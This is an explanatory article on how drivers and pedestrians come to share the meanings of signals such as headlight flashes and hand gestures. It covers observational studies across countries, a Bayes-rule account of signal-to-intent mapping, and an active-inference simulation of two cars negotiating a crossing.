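# How road users come to share the meaning of gestures and signals, and how machines can learn those meanings

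## What does it mean for a road signal to have a meaning?

Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians share the road by predicting what one another will do, and they use signals to make this easier. Some signals come from equipment, such as turn indicators and horns, and others are gestures of the hand or head. Road users also communicate a good deal through movement alone, as when a car slows well before a crossing. Psychologists, linguists and engineers all study how such signals acquire meaning. Engineers have a practical reason to do so, because automated vehicles, which drive themselves for all or part of a trip, have to read these signals and send some of their own.

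The same road signal can have opposite meanings. For example, two cars approach each other on a street where parked vans leave room for only one. Both slow down, and one driver flashes the headlights. The other driver can take the flash as "come through, I'll wait" or as "stay there, I'm coming". If the other driver misunderstands, both cars sit still for a few seconds when the sender meant to wait, or both enter the gap when the sender meant to go first.

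### Conflicts over space, and two ways of communicating

Much of the vocabulary for such encounters comes from *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020), a conceptual framework based on a review of earlier theories and observations of traffic. It starts from the space-sharing conflict, a situation in which two or more road users appear to intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. The road users need not be on a collision course. A conflict depends on how the situation looks to an observer, so it can exist for one person and not for another. For example, when a pedestrian walks towards the road while looking at a phone, an approaching driver who sees this is aware of a conflict, but the pedestrian, who has not noticed the car, is not.

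A conflict ends for an observer when they no longer think that both parties are heading for the same space at the same time. This can happen because someone changed speed or because the observer learned something new. A headlight flash can end a conflict by giving the observer new information before either car changes how it is moving.

A communicative act is anything a road user does that another can interpret as telling or asking them something. Markkula and colleagues divide these acts into implicit and explicit communication. Implicit communication also affects the road user's own movement or perception, such as slowing early at a gap or turning to look at a cyclist. Explicit communication, such as a wave, a horn or a flash of the lights, can be read as a message but leaves the road user's own movement and perception unchanged.

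Neither definition requires the sender to intend to communicate. In *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) describe a car that begins to drift towards a motorway lane. Drivers already in the lane will expect it to merge, even if its driver doesn't know they are there.

This division affects how much a newcomer has to learn. Slowing down is part of giving way, so the two would be linked even without a custom. A flash has no such link to waiting or going. It is symbolic, a term that *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018) takes from research on nonverbal communication. A symbolic signal is deliberate, its relation to what it stands for is arbitrary, and it works only if sender and receiver share the relevant knowledge.

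### What a signal can tell

A signal can convey what the sender is going to do, as a turn indicator or early braking does. It can also convey what the sender wants the other party to do, as a driver's beckoning hand does. And it can show that the sender has seen the other party, which a pedestrian looks for in a driver's face. Markkula and colleagues call these movement-signalling, movement-requesting and perception-signalling.

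One act often conveys several of these at once. A driver who waves "you go ahead" is mainly making a request, but is also announcing "I will go after you", because the driver is a party to the conflict and will have to move eventually. A police officer standing at the junction can make the same request without announcing a move of their own. Almost any signal aimed at a particular person also shows that the sender is aware of that person.

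The full scheme has seven kinds of behaviour. Besides the three above, there is behaviour that simply moves the road user, behaviour that lets the road user see, behaviour used to ask for somebody's attention, and behaviour that expresses thanks or annoyance. The categories overlap by design. For example, a driver uses a siren both to ask for attention and to ask others to make room.

Under this scheme, the two readings of the flash at the gap agree only that the sender has seen the other car. If the flash means "come through", it conveys that the sender will wait and wants the other driver to go. If it means "I'm coming", the sender intends to go first and wants the other driver to wait.

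Both uses occur in real traffic. In their table of behaviours from observational research, Markkula and colleagues list headlight flashes as a way to yield, to claim the right to go first, and to press a slower car ahead to speed up or move over. One of their sources for all three uses is a 2014 study of drivers by Portouli, Nathanael and Marmaras. The purposes in the table are the researchers' interpretations, since nobody can observe an intention directly. A driver who sees the flash also has to infer its purpose.

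### Convention, law and custom

Philosophers call an arbitrary link that works a convention. A convention is a regular way of acting that people keep to because others do, even though a different one would have worked as well. This definition descends from David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), whose account is arguably still the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). On that account, a convention solves a coordination problem, which is a situation where people gain by matching their actions and can do so in more than one way.

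The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses the example of driving on the right in the United States. Driving on the left would work equally well if everyone did it. People also don't need to have agreed on a convention in words. The philosopher David Hume gave the example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything. Similarly, "flash to give way" and "flash to go first" are both workable conventions, but problems arise when two drivers at the same gap follow different ones.

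The law sets the meaning of some signals. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty signed in Vienna, commits its member states to keeping their road rules in line with a common set. Under Article 14, a driver about to turn or move sideways must give warning with the direction indicator or, failing that, with an arm signal if possible. For officials directing traffic, Article 6 recommends that national law give an arm raised upright the meaning "attention, stop", except for drivers who can no longer stop safely. It also recommends that arms stretched out horizontally mean "stop" for traffic that would cut across the line of the arms. Road users must obey officials' instructions even where they contradict a traffic light.

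A legal definition does not remove all the guesswork. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the official British guidance, warns drivers who want to stop just after a side road that if they signal too early, others may think they are turning into it. The same flashing indicator means "I am turning" before the side road and "I am stopping" after it. Drivers should also remember that an indicator may mean nothing because someone forgot to cancel it.

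Other signals, such as the yielding flash, get their everyday meaning from custom alone. The treaty allows drivers to flash as a substitute for the horn, to avert an accident or to announce that they are about to overtake. It does not include giving way among the permitted purposes. Rule 110 of The Highway Code is stricter, since drivers should flash only to let others know that they are there. Under rule 111, nobody should assume that a flash is an invitation to proceed. In the seven-part scheme, the only message that rule 110 approves is a request for attention.

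British practice evidently differs. The UK Parliament petition *flashing headlights should mean 'you have my permission to go'*, submitted in the 2010–2015 parliament, argued that almost everyone already uses the flash that way. This is one petitioner's impression, not a measurement of what drivers do, but it shows how a driver can know the official meaning and still expect something else on the road.

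*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), a paper written largely at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, uses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's terms for the two beliefs such a driver holds. An empirical expectation is a belief about what people will do, drawn from past experience. A normative expectation is a belief about what people ought to do. On the road, normative expectations are shared beliefs about how road users ought to behave, whether or not anyone has written them into law.

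There are written rules for the narrow gap. Under Article 12 of the *Convention on Road Traffic*, a driver whose way is obstructed must slow down and if necessary stop for oncoming traffic, so if the vans stand on one side only, the driver on that side should wait. On a steep road too narrow for two vehicles, the driver going downhill should pull in, unless the uphill driver can use a lay-by ahead and so save someone from having to reverse. The treaty is much less helpful on a level street with vans on both sides, where drivers might flash their headlights.

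### What the receiver has to know

Besides knowing the local custom themselves, the sender has to count on the receiver knowing it, and the receiver has to count on the sender having done so. Common ground is what two parties take each other to know and believe in common. Two residents of the street with the parked vans may have this common ground about the custom. A resident who meets a car with foreign plates may have reason to doubt that the other driver shares it, and might do better to stop well short of the gap, since that signal depends less on the other driver knowing the custom.

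Rasouli and Tsotsos describe two accounts of how a receiver gets from a signal to its meaning, both from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's work on human communication. In the code model, sender and receiver share a table that matches signals to messages, and the receiver looks the signal up. In the inferential model, the receiver treats the signal as evidence and uses the context and their shared knowledge to work out what the sender probably intended. A raised arm at a junction comes close to a code, but the headlight flash can mean either "I'll wait" or "I'll go", so looking it up would not tell the receiver which one the sender meant.

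To make inferences, an agent needs a world model, also called a generative model. This is its internal model of how its surroundings, including other agents, produce what it observes and how those surroundings will change. The driver at the gap, for example, expects the oncoming car to keep slowing if the other driver means to wait, and to hold its speed or accelerate if not.

Schumann and colleagues give each driver in a computer simulation an explicit world model. It consists of a probability for each observation given the state of the world, and a probability for each next state given the present one and the action taken. The simulated driver observes, updates its beliefs about the other vehicle, and then compares possible courses of action. This work shows where knowledge of signals would fit in a world model, though it is not a finding about human minds. Knowing what a flash means is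 having an estimate, within that model, of which drivers flash and when.

### The mapping from signal to intent

That estimate can be written down. The signal-to-intent mapping is the connection a road user makes between a signal or gesture and what its sender intends to do or wants done. Formally it is the probability of each intention given the signal and the situation, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what it consists of:

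P(intent | signal, situation) ∝ P(signal | intent, situation) × P(intent | situation)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one computes the right-hand side for every possible intention and then scales the results to add up to one. The last term is the prior, which is what the receiver would believe without any signal. It depends on the priority rules, the road layout and the other car's speed. The middle term is the likelihood, which is how often drivers with a given intention send this signal in this kind of place. A pure code is the special case in which each signal occurs with only one intention.

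Here is the flash at the gap with invented numbers. In two places, A and B, the chance that an oncoming driver will yield is 0.3 before any signal. In place A, 40% of yielding drivers flash and 5% of the others do. In place B, 5% of yielding drivers flash and 30% of the others do. Over 1,000 encounters in each place:

| | Place A | Place B |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who yield | 300 | 300 |
| Yielding drivers who flash | 120 | 15 |
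| Other drivers who flash | 35 | 210 |
| All flashes | 155 | 225 |
| Chance that a flashing driver yields | 77% | 7% |

The flash, the gap and the prior are the same in both places. A flash raises the chance of yielding from 30% to about 77% in A but lowers it to about 7% in B. A driver who grew up in A and relies on that experience in B will take a flash as a fairly safe invitation to go, even though 14 out of 15 drivers who flash there do not yield.

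With the same numbers, the absence of a flash also changes the chance that an oncoming driver will yield. It lowers the chance slightly from the prior in A, to 21%, and raises it slightly in B, to 37%. The situation can also outweigh the signal, or at least weaken it. If the other car has already braked so firmly that the prior for yielding is 0.8, and the flashing rates stay the same, a flash in A raises the chance to 97%. In B it cuts the chance to 40%, because the flash conflicts with the braking, which makes the car seem to be stopping.

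The most telling case is a driver who understands both customs but does not know whether this is A or B. If the two seem equally likely, a flash raises the chance of yielding only from 30% to about 36%, which is little use. The driver has seen the signal clearly and knows everything it might mean, but does not know the habits of local drivers. Neither the headlights nor the rule book can show what those habits are, so they have to be learned, and they may have to be learned again elsewhere, since [drivers in different countries do use their headlights differently].

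A signal on a real street can also have more than two possible intentions behind it, because it has an intended recipient as well as a content. Safe Driving for Life's *Driving examiners give advice about flashing headlights* describes a driver called Emily who is approaching some parked cars when an oncoming driver flashes. The oncoming driver could be inviting Emily through, or inviting a driver waiting in a narrow side road to pull out. The waiting driver pulls out, and Emily has to brake hard. Even if both had known that a flash means "go" in this town, that would not have told them which of them it was for.

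A newcomer also can't learn the rates just by counting, because they see the flashes and what the cars do next, but not what the drivers intended. If the newcomer hesitates after a flash, a driver who had meant to wait may lose patience and go first, and the encounter then looks like evidence for the wrong custom.

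## Which gestures and signals do road users use, and do they agree on what they mean?

Researchers who count signals at crossings find that drivers and pedestrians use explicit ones, such as a wave, a flash of the headlights or a horn, in only a few per cent of encounters. They settle the rest through speed, position and a turn of the head. It is harder to establish whether people agree on what the explicit signals mean, because observers can count them but have to guess what each one was for.

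### How often people signal

In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) observed six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich where pedestrians cross without traffic lights. They worked outside the rush hour on weekdays in November and December 2017. One observer followed a pedestrian from a few metres short of the road to the far side, while a second watched the driver. Of 989 observations, 701 were interactions in which the pedestrian and a vehicle approached the same space at about the same time.

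| Site | Pedestrians who gestured | Drivers who gestured | Vehicles that flashed | Vehicles that slowed for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, intersection | 8 of 199 | 3 of 138 | 1 of 196 | 59 of 200 |
| Athens, intersection | 9 of 211 | 5 of 168 | 1 of 211 | 36 of 211 |
| Munich, intersection | 4 of 107 | 5 of 50 | 0 of 107 | 23 of 107 |
| Munich, traffic island | 9 of 87 | 3 of 53 | 0 of 87 | 10 of 87 |
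| Munich, jaywalking site | 0 of 25 | no data | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Munich, zebra crossing | 8 of 71 | 3 of 66 | 0 of 71 | 52 of 71 |
| All sites | 38 of 700 | 19 of 475 | 2 of 697 | 180 of 701 |

About 5% of pedestrians and 4% of drivers made a hand gesture. Two vehicles flashed their headlights, and no vehicle sounded its horn. The figure for drivers is the least certain because the observers had data on drivers' hands in only two thirds of the interactions.

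Pedestrians mostly watched the traffic and adjusted to it. About 89% looked towards the approaching vehicle, and an average of four in five across the sites slowed down or stopped before crossing. At the three intersections, 144 pedestrians also answered a questionnaire straight after crossing. They said they relied mainly on cues such as the vehicle's speed and distance, and about half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. Only 27% said they used eye contact to show that they wanted to cross. These answers cover only what people noticed themselves doing, and the observers could not check them. The observers had planned to record eye contact but dropped it after a pilot because they could not tell when it had happened.

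Movement can also be hard to read. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a review, reports that pedestrians set off quickly when a vehicle braked early and lightly, but that a yielding vehicle could confuse them if it approached slowly. More pedestrians crossed in front of faster vehicles than slower ones when both would take the same time to arrive. The faster vehicle is further away in that case, so pedestrians may have been judging by distance and taking more risk than they realised.

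Some movement cues are easy to mistake for their opposite. In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, Lee and Domeyer describe an experiment in which drivers and pedestrians met in linked simulators. The drivers steered slightly towards pedestrians when they were giving way and away from them when they were not. A pedestrian could easily think that a car steering away was making room for them, when its driver was not giving way.

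### Why the percentages differ

Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017), in *Agreeing To Cross*, coded 654 samples of pedestrian behaviour in video from cameras behind the windscreen. Their dataset, Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD), contains 346 short clips, most of them from Kremenchuk in Ukraine, cut from about 240 hours of driving. The pedestrians' first sign of attention before crossing was a look at the traffic in 328 cases and a quick glance in 37. Pedestrians also made 13 hand gestures and 11 nods, usually in response to something the driver had done and mostly to thank the driver or give way.

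Those 24 nods and gestures make up about 4% of the samples but 15% of the 162 responses to drivers, and 15% is the figure in the paper's conclusion. Explicit communication can therefore look very rare or fairly common, depending on the total it is measured against. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary traffic, because the researchers picked the clips.

Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, also coded video, choosing busy traffic in which people had to negotiate efficiently. They still found that explicit communication was "rare to non-existent" and that eye contact played no major role. According to later authors, Dey found in fieldwork that year that 96% of pedestrians at a crosswalk made no explicit gesture to drivers, and that no driver gestured to a pedestrian.

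*Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018), a survey of the field, cites a similar finding that nearly 97% of pedestrians do not communicate explicitly with drivers. The remainder is probably the source of the 2.7% sometimes given for crossings where the pedestrian signals explicitly. That figure is too precise, because such counts depend heavily on the site and on what the coders treat as a signal. A fair summary of these observations is that between 2% and 6% of pedestrians signal explicitly to drivers.

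Cameras can miss gestures. *Analysis of Implicit Communication of Motorists and Cyclists in Intersection* (2022) covers 206 encounters in Braunschweig, Germany, between drivers turning right and cyclists who had priority over them. The cyclist went first in 86% of cases. The researchers adapted an earlier classification but dropped its category for cyclists who give up their priority with a wave, because their video was too coarse to show a wave. They classed the remaining 14% of cases as drivers forcing their way through, though some of those drivers may have been waved ahead.

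Drivers on motorways also seem to pay most attention to movement and context. Lee and Domeyer describe a German study in which drivers commented aloud on lane changes. Of the cues they mentioned, 42% were movements and 45% were features of the context, such as the spacing between vehicles. Only 13% were explicit signals such as indicators, even though the law requires drivers to indicate when they change lanes.

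### Whether rare signals matter

Lee and colleagues conclude that automated vehicles may have little need for explicit communication on roads like the ones they watched. They limit this conclusion to streets with a speed limit of about 50 km/h, and add that explicit signals may be more common on slower roads, at short distances and in deadlocks, where each party waits for the other.

Road users may gesture rarely overall but often when it is unclear who should go first. Suppose, for illustration, that movement and the priority rules settle 950 of 1,000 encounters, and that nobody is sure who should go in the other 50. If people gesture in 10 of the clear encounters and 30 of the unclear ones, the overall rate is 4%, but the rate in unclear encounters is 60%. If they gesture in 38 clear encounters and 2 unclear ones, both rates are 4%. Researchers therefore need to count clear and unclear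 encounters separately to find out whether people gesture more in the unclear ones.

In *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area*, Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues (2025) searched video of everyday driving for occasions when a driver yielded to a pedestrian. They found that gestures were more common in ambiguous situations than in regulated ones. Drivers gestured to sort out who should go first, while pedestrians gestured to say thanks. The sample includes only drivers who yielded, so it leaves out waves that failed to get a driver to yield and signals from drivers who meant to go first.

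American recordings that Lee and Domeyer describe are consistent with this. In 60% of encounters, the driver and the pedestrian exchanged cues in both directions, counting movement and gaze as well as waving. Two-way exchanges between moving road users were least common at zebra crossings and stop signs, where there is less to negotiate. Explicit cues became more frequent as road users got closer to each other and had less time left to negotiate by speed alone.

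Some evidence suggests that road users don't always gesture more when priority is unclear. Dey and Terken chose traffic that needed negotiation and still saw hardly any gestures. In Munich, Lee and colleagues found that pedestrians gestured most at the zebra crossing, where the priority rule is clear. These pedestrians may have been thanking drivers, since most vehicles there slowed for them, but the study put all waves and raised hands into one category, so we can't confirm this from its counts. Pedestrians gestured nearly as often at the Munich traffic island, where drivers had priority, so the clarity of the rule can't be the whole explanation.

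Counts of gestures should separate thanks from requests. Pedestrians give thanks when the conflict is over or nearly over, so misreading the gesture does little harm. They make yielding gestures while it is still undecided who will go first. Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe pedestrians who did not cross even though the driver had slowed or stopped for them. Some were hesitating, and others were yielding to the driver, often with a hand gesture. When a pedestrian yields this way, each party is offering the other the right to go, and a driver who misses the gesture will wait for someone who isn't going to cross.

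Gestures also seem to change what drivers do. *Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026) cites a study in Qatar in which drivers' yielding rate was 2.8 times higher when pedestrians gestured to them. If the pedestrians chose when to gesture, part of the difference could arise because they gestured to drivers who already looked likely to stop. But a difference that large still suggests that the gestures had some effect.

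Explicit signals are rare, which Schumann and colleagues try to explain with their simulated drivers, but on this evidence their rarity is a poor reason to ignore them. The case for considering them is stronger for drivers' gestures than for pedestrians', many of which express thanks. This case rests on a few studies, and the Boston comparison needs repeating with drivers who did not yield.

### Which gestures pedestrians make

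Brand and Schmitz identified 18 relevant pedestrian gestures in *Identifying hand gestures for pedestrian-driver communication*. They studied 20 participants in traffic scenes, both in virtual reality and in a real setting, and compared the results with gestures they observed in traffic. Participants made the same types of gesture, with similar expressiveness, in both settings, but gestures in natural traffic were less expressive than in the experiment.

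The video collection from this work groups the 18 movements under nine meanings, according to Mahdi and colleagues, who reused it. The meanings are stopping, waiving priority, warning, thanking, calling a taxi, greeting, not understanding, agreeing and disagreeing. There are thus about two movements for every meaning, and stopping alone has at least five, including a raised hand and an arm held out like a barrier. Mahdi and colleagues combined part of this set with gestures from other research, including work on pedestrians in Beijing and on Chinese traffic police:

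| Movement | Position | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hand raised | Above the head | Stop, or pull over |
| Hand raised | Level with the head | Thanks or a greeting |
| Hand waved | Near the head and shoulders | A greeting |
| Arm or hand held out | Chest | Stop |
| Arm waved up and down | Chest to hip | Stop or slow down |
| Arm swung from side to side | Chest to hip | Go ahead |
| Thumb up | Chest | Thanks or a greeting |

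Some of these gestures look similar but mean different things. A raised hand is a request to stop if it is above the head and a thank-you if it is beside the head. Waving an arm up and down means "slow down", while swinging it sideways means "go". The original collection also has a sideways wave labelled "Stop it!", so a driver who sees an arm moving from side to side could take it to mean either "go" or "stop". Mahdi and colleagues left that wave out because it did not fit their definition of a stop gesture.

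People make smaller gestures on a real street than in an experiment, so these differences shrink further there. A pedestrian with a bag in one hand may lift the other only to shoulder height. Mahdi and colleagues found that even in clear, staged videos, the hand positions for "stop" overlapped with those for "thanks" and "hello", so their classification program had trouble with "stop".

*Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (2025) cites a large observational study which found that not all hand movements by pedestrians are intentional gestures. People near a road also adjust their hair, point things out to friends and wave to somebody on the other side. A receiver mapping signals to intents therefore has to allow for the possibility that the sender has no message for them.

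The inventory may also be too small. *Mapping Pedestrian-to-Driver Gestures* (2024) examined 1,094 comments from 20 Reddit discussions in which people described what they signal to drivers. They used gestures to show urgency, negotiate space, give warnings and express needs unrelated to crossing. The analysis found differences between individuals, cultures and places. People who discuss traffic online are not a random sample, and they remember striking encounters better than dull ones, so the comments are evidence of the range of messages but not of how often people send them.

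### Whether the receiver gets the same message

An inventory like this starts from a meaning and collects the movements that express it, which supplies part of the likelihood in Bayes' rule. A driver has to do the reverse and infer the intention from the movement. Drivers may not understand a gesture even when the people making it agree on its meaning. Twenty participants could all raise a hand to say "stop", and a driver could still be unsure what they meant because people also raise a hand to say "thank you".

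Rasouli and Tsotsos stress how much receivers depend on context. They argue that pedestrians and drivers have no official set of signals and that most of the signals they use are ambiguous. To illustrate this, they show pictures of pedestrians' hand gestures in traffic without the surrounding situation. They also report that more than a quarter of traffic conflicts arise from a lack of effective communication between road users. This figure covers people who sent no signal as well as people whose signal failed, so it does not measure how often signals are misunderstood. Better agreement on meanings would help only those whose signal failed.

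At campus crosswalks in the United States, researchers found a consensus on what hand gestures between pedestrians and drivers meant, even though the population was fairly diverse. However, agreement is more likely on a campus than in a town full of visitors, because the same people use the same crossings every day.

Studies comparing countries more often find differences in which signals people use than in what a signal means. An online study of crosswalks without traffic lights found that Japanese pedestrians tended to use eye contact, while Americans tended to raise a hand. Lee and colleagues found that eye contact was a more common way to show an intention to cross in Athens than in Leeds or Munich, though they warn that road design and traffic density may have contributed to the difference.

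*Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (2024) lists drivers' gestures by country. For example, French drivers raise a hand in thanks, Saudi drivers put a hand to the chest in acknowledgement, and German drivers beckon another driver to proceed. The list should be read with caution because it gives the "shaka" as the Japanese way to say thanks, though this is better known as the Hawaiian "hang loose" sign, which the same list describes under the United States. The list also doesn't show whether a foreigner would misread any of these gestures.

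If a country has its own way of saying thanks, a visitor will miss some thanks, which does little harm. Mistakes become dangerous when the same signal goes with opposite intentions in different places, as in the invented places A and B.

### Headlights across borders

Headlight flashing is the clearest candidate for a signal with opposite meanings in different countries. Many British drivers flash to let somebody go first, although The Highway Code tells other road users not to rely on this. In the Philippines, drivers can flash to offer the right of way or to claim it, and by custom the driver who flashes first at a crossroads goes first. A British visitor waiting at a Philippine crossroads may therefore mistake a flash for an invitation and pull out in front of a driver who is claiming the right of way.

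Official rules differ too. California's Vehicle Code requires a driver who is being overtaken to move safely to the right after the vehicle behind sounds its horn or briefly flashes its headlights, except where passing on the right is permitted. The flash therefore creates a duty, whereas The Highway Code allows drivers to flash only to let others know they are there. South Australia bars ordinary drivers from flashing their headlights except in an emergency or just before overtaking.

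These laws and customs show that the flash has no common meaning worldwide, but they do not give the flashing rates a driver would need for the calculation in places A and B. To measure those rates, researchers would have to record flashes in several countries, along with what each sender did next and, if possible, what the sender meant. The video from Leeds, Athens and Munich would be of little use because it contains only two flashes in nearly 700 encounters.

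One comprehension test suggests that pedestrians can read a flash as an offer. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models* cites a finding that pedestrians understood flashing headlights as a sign of yielding better than they understood a new kind of light band. This finding only compares two signals, so it doesn't show that pedestrians understood the flash reliably. It also doesn't necessarily apply to the narrow gap, where the receiver is a driver who might expect the flash to be a claim.

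The other car's movement can help that driver tell whether the other driver is offering to give way or claiming priority, but this clue is gone once both cars have stopped at the parked vans.

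## What does a shared meaning change when two vehicles meet?

An agreed signal ought to help two drivers who have both stopped at the parked vans, but its effect is hard to measure in real traffic because researchers would need many nearly identical encounters with and without it. Schumann and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Waymo instead used a computer simulation in which two cars approach the same crossing and their drivers have priority rules, signals, both or neither. They did not compare the results with human driving.

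### How a simulated driver decides

The simulated drivers work by active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents update beliefs and choose actions so as to meet their preferences and reduce their uncertainty. Each driver has its own world model and uses it in five steps:

1. The driver updates its beliefs by combining what it observes with what it expected to observe. It keeps many samples, called particles, each of which is one possible state of the two cars. The more the particles agree, the surer the driver is.
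2. It predicts the other car's movement by running the particles forward in time. Futures in which the other car breaks a rule count for less. For example, a future in which it speeds gets a fiftieth of its usual weight.
3. It generates candidate plans, which are sequences of accelerations and braking. It starts with random ones, keeps the most promising and tries more like them.
4. It gives each plan a score, called the expected free energy, and picks the plan with the lowest.
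5. It keeps to this plan until enough surprise has accumulated, and then makes a new one.

The score has two parts, which the driver adds up over the length of the plan:

expected free energy = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value)

Pragmatic value measures how well the expected observations match the driver's preferences, such as keeping its speed, braking gently, obeying the rules and, above all, not colliding. Epistemic value measures how much the plan is expected to reduce the driver's uncertainty. A plan can therefore score well because it gets the driver across safely or because it helps the driver learn something useful.

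Surprise in step 5 is the gap between the pragmatic value that the driver now expects from its plan and the best value possible. The driver adds up these gaps over time. While the total is below a threshold, the driver only extends its old plan by one action. When the total reaches the threshold, the driver searches for an entirely new plan. Because the total takes time to build up, the simulated driver has a reaction time, which is shorter for more serious threats.

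The five steps come from a model of a single driver avoiding a crash, and this part has been tested against human data. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) compared the simulated driver with people in several kinds of emergency. In one, an oncoming car in a driving simulator steered into the participant's lane. When it came in at a medium angle, most participants collided with it, and so did the simulated driver, in 82% of runs. One reason the simulated driver failed to find a way to avoid the car in time was that it expected the car to return to its own lane, as the rules require.

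The later model simulates a complete driver in each car because two cars at a crossing react to each other, whereas the other car in those emergencies did not react to the driver.

### Asking, and signalling that one will yield

Schumann and colleagues add two communicative acts. A driver can ask what the other driver intends to do, or signal an intention to yield. They don't specify what these acts look like, but suggest that a person might ask by seeking eye contact and signal yielding with a hand gesture. Neither act means "I'm going first", so the ambiguity of the headlight flash cannot arise.

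The simulated receiver's belief that the other driver has signalled yielding is a number between 0 and 1. Seeing the signal counts as eight observations in favour, while a moment without it counts as only 0.15 of an observation against. For a receiver who starts at 0.5 with no evidence either way, one signal would raise the belief to 0.9, and one moment without a signal would lower it to about 0.47. The belief therefore stays raised for some time after a signal stops.

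This belief changes the prediction in step 2. Futures in which the other car crosses first get a lower weight once the belief exceeds 0.3:

weight = 1 − 1.4 × (belief − 0.3)

The weight is 0.72 at a belief of 0.5 and 0.02 at a belief of 1, so a driver who is certain of having seen the signal considers going back on it as unlikely as breaking a traffic rule. In the invented place A, a flash raised the other driver's chance of yielding from 30% to 77%. Applying a weight of 0.02 once to the same 30% would raise it to about 96%.

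The receiver now expects the other car to slow down, so it predicts little risk of a collision and can choose a plan to cross. It also no longer loses pragmatic value by going out of turn, so a yield signal overrides the priority rule.

A simulated driver incurs a penalty of 0.125 for the effort of sending a signal. The penalty is 10,000 if the driver plans to go second and doesn't answer when asked, or if it signals that it is yielding when it has priority. With these penalties, the driver will practically always give an honest answer.

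### When it is worth asking

Asking is useful only if the driver expects to learn something from the reply. Its epistemic value is the difference between two amounts of uncertainty:

epistemic value = uncertainty about the coming observation − expected ambiguity

Expected ambiguity is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the driver knew the other's intention. It is high when people with the same intention send different signals. In the simulation it is zero for a driver who asks, because that driver expects a clear and honest reply. The value of asking then equals the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, of the belief *p* that the other driver will yield:

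value of asking = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. The driver asks when the value is greater than the cost. The table compares an invented cost of 0.4 with the 0.125 in the paper:

| Belief that the other will yield | Value of asking | Value minus a cost of 0.4 | Value minus a cost of 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
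| 0.9 | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | −0.34 | −0.07 |

At a cost of 0.4, the driver asks when its belief that the other will yield is 0.5, but not when it is 0.9. It also doesn't ask at 0.1, since it is then just as sure that the other will not yield. At the paper's lower cost, the driver asks whenever its belief is between about 0.03 and 0.97.

If there is a stop sign, Schumann and colleagues multiply the cost of asking by ten until the driver has stopped. The cost is then 1.25, which is more than asking can be worth, so drivers don't ask while approaching the sign.

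The formula also shows what drivers lose when they do not share a meaning. Suppose a driver in the invented place A thinks there is a 30% chance that the other driver will yield, which is an uncertainty of 0.61 nats. If the driver knows the custom in A, watching for a flash removes 0.09 nats on average. If the driver doesn't know whether this is A or B, watching for one removes only 0.002 nats, because the ambiguity cancels almost all the information.

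### The same crossing with and without signals

Both cars start at 10 metres per second. Car A is 65 metres from the crossing, and car B is the same distance away or 1.5, 3, 5, 15 or 25 metres farther. Schumann and colleagues ran each starting gap 50 times under each of four conditions. The runs differ because the predictions and plans contain some randomness. The rules are a stop sign and "first come, first go". Even without these rules, the drivers expect each other to stay in their lane and obey the speed limit.

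| What the drivers can use | Deadlocks at equal distances | 95% interval | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement alone | Probably 48% | 35–61% | With a lead of 5 metres or more, the leading car always goes first |
| Movement and rules | 20% | 11–33% | Some deadlocks even when one car has a large lead |
| Movement and signals | 0% | 0–7% | No deadlocks at any starting gap |
| Movement, rules and signals | 0% | 0–7% | A few deadlocks at other starting gaps |

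The paper gives the first figure as "489%", but the true figure is probably 48%, or 24 of the 50 runs. The paper also says these deadlocks happen in nearly every second case, and 50 runs can only produce even percentages. The intervals in the table are calculated from the number of runs, using the paper's statistical method.

When one car has a clear lead, the drivers can work out who goes first from movement alone. In one run, car A was 5 metres ahead, and both drivers at first predicted a collision. The driver of A thought B was unlikely to speed up, since that would break the speed limit, while the driver of B thought A might well slow down. Surprise therefore accumulated faster for the driver of B, who braked after 3.8 seconds. The driver of A noticed this at 4.4 seconds and drove on without braking.

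When the cars are level, each driver brakes to let the other pass. If one brakes harder, the other sees the gap growing and goes. If they brake equally hard, both cars stop, and each driver thinks the other might set off at any moment. This deadlock looks much like the one at the parked vans.

The stop sign helps by making both cars brake harder, which gives random differences more chance to separate them. The priority rule helps by letting a driver act on a lead that would otherwise be too small to rely on. But the drivers have to agree on who arrived first. In one run, B stopped and judged that A was closer to the crossing. Just over half a second later, A stopped and judged that B was closer. Drivers in the simulation do not revise this judgement once they have stopped, so each kept waiting for the other.

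The stop sign also creates a new problem for cars with a clear lead. If the leading car brakes early and the car behind brakes late and hard, the car behind can be in front by the time it stops. Both drivers may then believe they have priority. Even so, collisions occurred in less than 1% of simulations.

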